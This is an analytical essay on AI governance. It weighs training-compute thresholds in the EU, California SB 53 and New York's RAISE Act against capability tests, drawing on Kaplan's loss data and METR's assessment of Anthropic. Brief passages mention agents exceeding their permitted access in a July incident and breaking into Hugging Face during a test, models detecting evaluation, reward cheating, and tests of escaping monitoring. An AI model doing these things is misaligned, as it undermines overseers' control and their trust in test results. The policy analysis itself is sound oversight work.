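Regulating systems raises a different problem because they change constantly. The small firm might connect its assistant to a payroll service on Monday and switch to a newer model on Wednesday, while the assistant's stored notes grow every day. The EU Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but small changes to an agent can add up to a large one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the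 Act's requirements.

They advise providers to begin with a full list of the actions an agent can take in the outside world, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A legislature could use the same list to decide when duties begin. For example, it could require a spending limit and a record of every transaction once an agent can make payments, whichever model it uses. The firm would know when the duty applied because it would have granted the access. Small changes to the scaffold wouldn't trigger new duties unless they gave the agent a new power.

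Such a rule would suit the small firm's assistant much better than a compute threshold does. It would not have stopped the July incident, because OpenAI had never given those agents permission to use the internet. Preventing that kind of failure requires duties that apply while the developer is still testing a model, before there is a finished system to define.

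## Which predicts danger better, training compute or tested capability?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That count covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

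California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply the term "frontier model" only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Claude model below that threshold isn't a frontier model in either state, even if it was the most capable model available when it came out. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that the Fable and Mythos models were above it. But California requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish one for a new model below the threshold.

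According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. If he is right, a new company could build the world's best model and never count as a frontier developer under either law. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 instead. The company has an interest in how governments regulate it, but this disclosure is easier to believe because it invites more regulation of the company's own models.

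### From compute to loss to capability

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds depends on three correlations, between compute and loss, between loss and capability, and between capability and risk. Better algorithms weaken the first because they reach the same loss with less compute. Kaplan's data show how much reinforcement learning has weakened the correlation between loss and capability.

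The table gives figures from his post, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The two companies measure loss on different text, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
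| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A law that restricted models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Total training compute is a somewhat better measure than loss here because it includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how well a developer chose the tasks the model trained on.

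Measured capabilities can also lag behind improvements in training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but measured capabilities haven't accelerated to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is useful here because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a maximum as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which is earlier than most capability tests.

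Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but doubts that it would make a good limit by itself. A developer can make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, such as by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making the finished product look worse is more expensive. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the hypothetical example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly but could still do almost anything. They support a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules, though they think other ways of slowing development would be better.

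A limit on loss might also push developers towards small base models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He reports automated tests of four models with similar later training, in which scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to settle the question.

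He would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- a combined score for the finished model's capabilities
- tests of whether the model can escape monitoring
- the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Training compute isn't on the list, although Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. A company's total compute may therefore still be a good sign that it could build a dangerous model, even if the size of one training run no longer is. That supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies based on their spending.

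### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). The sixfold rate is uncertain, so the table also shows slower and faster rates.

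| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the sixfold rate would cut the cost of the computation from about $70 million to about $2 million in two years, even if chips did not get cheaper.

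Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic suggests, would restore about 15 months of coverage. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to divide the threshold by six every year. The rule would soon apply to models from universities and small companies, nearly all of them harmless.

However, many efficiency improvements work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If companies measure their gains on their largest models, the gains may be smaller for anyone using less compute. In the example above, if the second year's gain were only fourfold, the requirement would be 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10^24.

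Nesov points out that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and later methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. A fixed compute threshold might therefore keep covering the largest models for a while. It would still miss later models that match them with less compute, and these may be just as dangerous.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it compute for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that shifting computation from training to use could derail AI regulation based on training compute.

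The amounts are easy to estimate. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

to train, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP. If the same model works as an agent and processes 50 million tokens on one job, it uses about 10^19, which is 100,000 times as much. The agent might find a security flaw that the short answer would have missed, but the legal count is 9 × 10^24 in both cases.

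Ord distinguishes this from computation that a developer uses inside the laboratory, for example to have a model work through hard problems at length and then train a new model on the best solutions. The EU's guidelines count the laboratory computation because it contributes to the new model's training, but they can't count the computation customers use later.

The shift has one advantage for regulators. If a model is dangerous only when someone spends heavily on running it, an attacker with little money gains less from stealing or downloading its weights, and a cloud company might notice the spending. A regulator could set a separate threshold for computation at the time of use, but many harmless jobs, such as answering millions of customers' questions, also take a lot of it. The threshold would have to apply to computation on one task, but in the Navier–Stokes case it was hard even to say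 what counted as one system.

### Loopholes and repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could keep a capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a small model into a larger one, and running a model with extra computation. These engineering techniques can also be legal loopholes, because whether their compute counts toward the threshold depends on how a statute describes training.

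The natural fix for the first three is to count the borrowed compute as well. If a developer expands a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 4 × 10^25 of further training, the law should count 1.2 × 10^26. Otherwise the developer could split one large run into two smaller ones and call the second a new model. California's rule on later training already partly does this.

The gap left by distillation is harder to close. The EU doesn't count the teacher model's training compute toward the new model's total. Counting it would close the gap, but the rule would then also cover someone who fine-tunes a tiny model on a few hundred answers from a commercial chatbot. Large models also now write a lot of the text on the internet, so almost any new model learns from them to some extent. The rule would need to set a minimum amount of deliberate teaching, which developers would dispute.

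Distributed training makes a model's compute harder to see, though it doesn't reduce the amount needed. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on computers spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any frontier threshold. Executive Order 14110 had required reports on very large computing clusters, but only where the machines were in a single data centre. A company that divided the same machines among ten sites could have avoided that duty. A law that counts each model's total compute still applies to distributed training, but inspectors would need records from every site to check the total.

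This matters most for treaties, because a government that wants to cheat won't report how much training compute it used. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a hidden project may need fewer chips than the drafters assumed.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that these problems go deeper than loopholes, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B, a model with about 22 times as many parameters. The example is a little weaker than the difference in size suggests, because Llama learned from much more text. By the 6ND formula, Llama still took only about a fifth of the training compute, roughly 7 × 10^23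 FLOP against Falcon's 4 × 10^24.

Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. An index would be harder to evade than a single number, but it would also be harder for companies to predict, and someone would have to decide how much each sign counts. Her criticism is stronger against laws that treat compute as proof of danger than against Heim and Koessler, who use it only to decide which models to test. But their approach works only if dangerous models exceed the threshold, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some could fall below 10^26 operations.

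### What a test can and can't show

A capability test measures the ability itself, so none of these changes in training can directly distort its results. For biological weapons, a test might ask novices to work through a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. Testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate, an approach described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

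Small trials give limited reassurance. Suppose 30 novices use the model and none succeeds. If each novice's true chance of success were 5%, all 30 would still fail about one time in five, since 0.95^30 ≈ 0.21. A 5% chance would be alarming for a weapon that thousands of people might try to make.

Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Claude Mythos Preview broke into the AI Security Institute's first simulated network in three attempts out of ten, so a tester who stopped after one attempt would probably have reported a failure. Better tools, a larger budget or a better scaffold can raise the success rate without any change to the model. Failed attacks therefore don't rule out an ability that one success in a fair test would prove. Models can also detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

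Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A ten-point rise on an index may be a large improvement in one range and a small one in another. This matters little for a rule that depends on whether a model can break into a particular kind of network, because the answer is yes or no. But it is a serious problem for rules about speed, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

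### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what outside testers can learn with unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use.

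METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is uncertain. Using AECI scores alone, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This finding agrees with Kaplan's account and comes from people outside the company. A regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change.

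The cause is less clear. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous commentator, suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models practise long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and agents were then too weak to have helped much with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

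Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for a threshold based on automated research, but much less for a compute threshold, because both involve better methods that would not show up as a larger training run.

Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard it is to apply a cutoff to uncertain estimates. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic itself decided whether they had, and the estimates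 were uncertain enough to make either answer defensible.

The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. That is a legitimate worry if the aim is to slow AI down, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment much as they once had to trust Anthropic's. They would have the same problem with a government inspector, though a court could at least order the inspector to produce the evidence.

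### Testing takes time

METR's review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and was published on 5 November. By then the company had built stronger ones. 机器之心 lists an unreleased model from September with an AECI score of 181.8, higher than the 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by early December. Another unreleased model, from November, scored 186.3. A law that required tests only before public release would not have covered any of these internal models.

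Some of the risk exists before a model is tested. A thief could copy the weights during training, and employees may start using the model as soon as it works. Testing can also cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a cybersecurity test.

Testing every model would also take a lot of labor. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Doing as much for each of the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would take about 4,500 person-weeks, or roughly 90 people working for a year. Many of those models will be close copies of one another, so the real figure should be lower. But thorough testers are scarce, and a regulator needs an easy way to decide which models they should test first.

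### Compute first, tests second

Tested capability predicts danger better than training compute does, but compute is known earlier. A law could use both, as Heim and Koessler proposed, with compute as an initial filter and test results as the basis for the decision. The 2026 disclosures mostly affect where a legislature should set the compute threshold and how much it can rely on that threshold alone.

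A filter should err towards including too many models, because missing a dangerous one may do much more harm than making a developer run some unnecessary tests. For now, a threshold of 10^25 would be a better filter than 10^26, provided the first round of testing was short. The legislature would also need a second criterion for covering models. It could cover any model that matches the tested abilities of one already above the threshold, as the EU does when it designates models below 10^25. It could also cover everything built by companies whose total compute is very large, including models they use only internally.

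Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that relies less on a single threshold in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower development at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

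Embedded evaluators would help with the timing. With access like an employee's, they could see a dangerous model during training, without waiting for a release or a report. They could also check whether a developer had split one run into several to stay under a threshold. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and METR's redactions show that access doesn't guarantee publication.

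The waiting period has the difficulty Lewis identified. Somebody must decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last, and that depends on a scale. Suppose the law required a wait after any rise of at least five AECI points. The September model would have triggered it, since it was 6 points above the August one, but the November model would not, because it was only 4.5 points above September's, even though it was 10.5 above August's. Measuring from the last model that had completed a waiting period would prevent developers from avoiding the rule in small steps, but it wouldn't show that five points was the right threshold.

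Congress has passed none of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want to act on AI, but that the White House could be unreceptive to a bill.

### Data that would show whether it works

The combined rule fails if dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, or if models pass the tests and later prove dangerous. Governments could look for both kinds of failure.

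| What to collect | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Total training compute and test results for every model at the large developers, released or not | How often a dangerous ability appears below the threshold |
| Tests of a random sample of models below the threshold | Whether the filter misses models that nobody suspected |
| A repeat of each test six months later, with better tools and a larger budget | How much the first test underestimated the model |
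| The dates on which a model crossed the threshold, completed testing and first did real work | Whether the warning came early enough to be useful |

The random sample is probably the most neglected of these, because regulators have little reason to test models that are already exempt. The sample needn't be huge. If testers examined 60 exempt models and found no dangerous ability, the true share of dangerous ones would probably be below 5%, because at a share of 5% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.95^60). That result would be reassuring for a filter against ordinary harms, but not for one meant to prevent a catastrophe, where missing even one model in a hundred could be too many.

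Some of the other data already exist inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures describe a whole company, but to test a compute threshold, a regulator would also need each model's training compute. So far Anthropic has disclosed only that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, without naming them.
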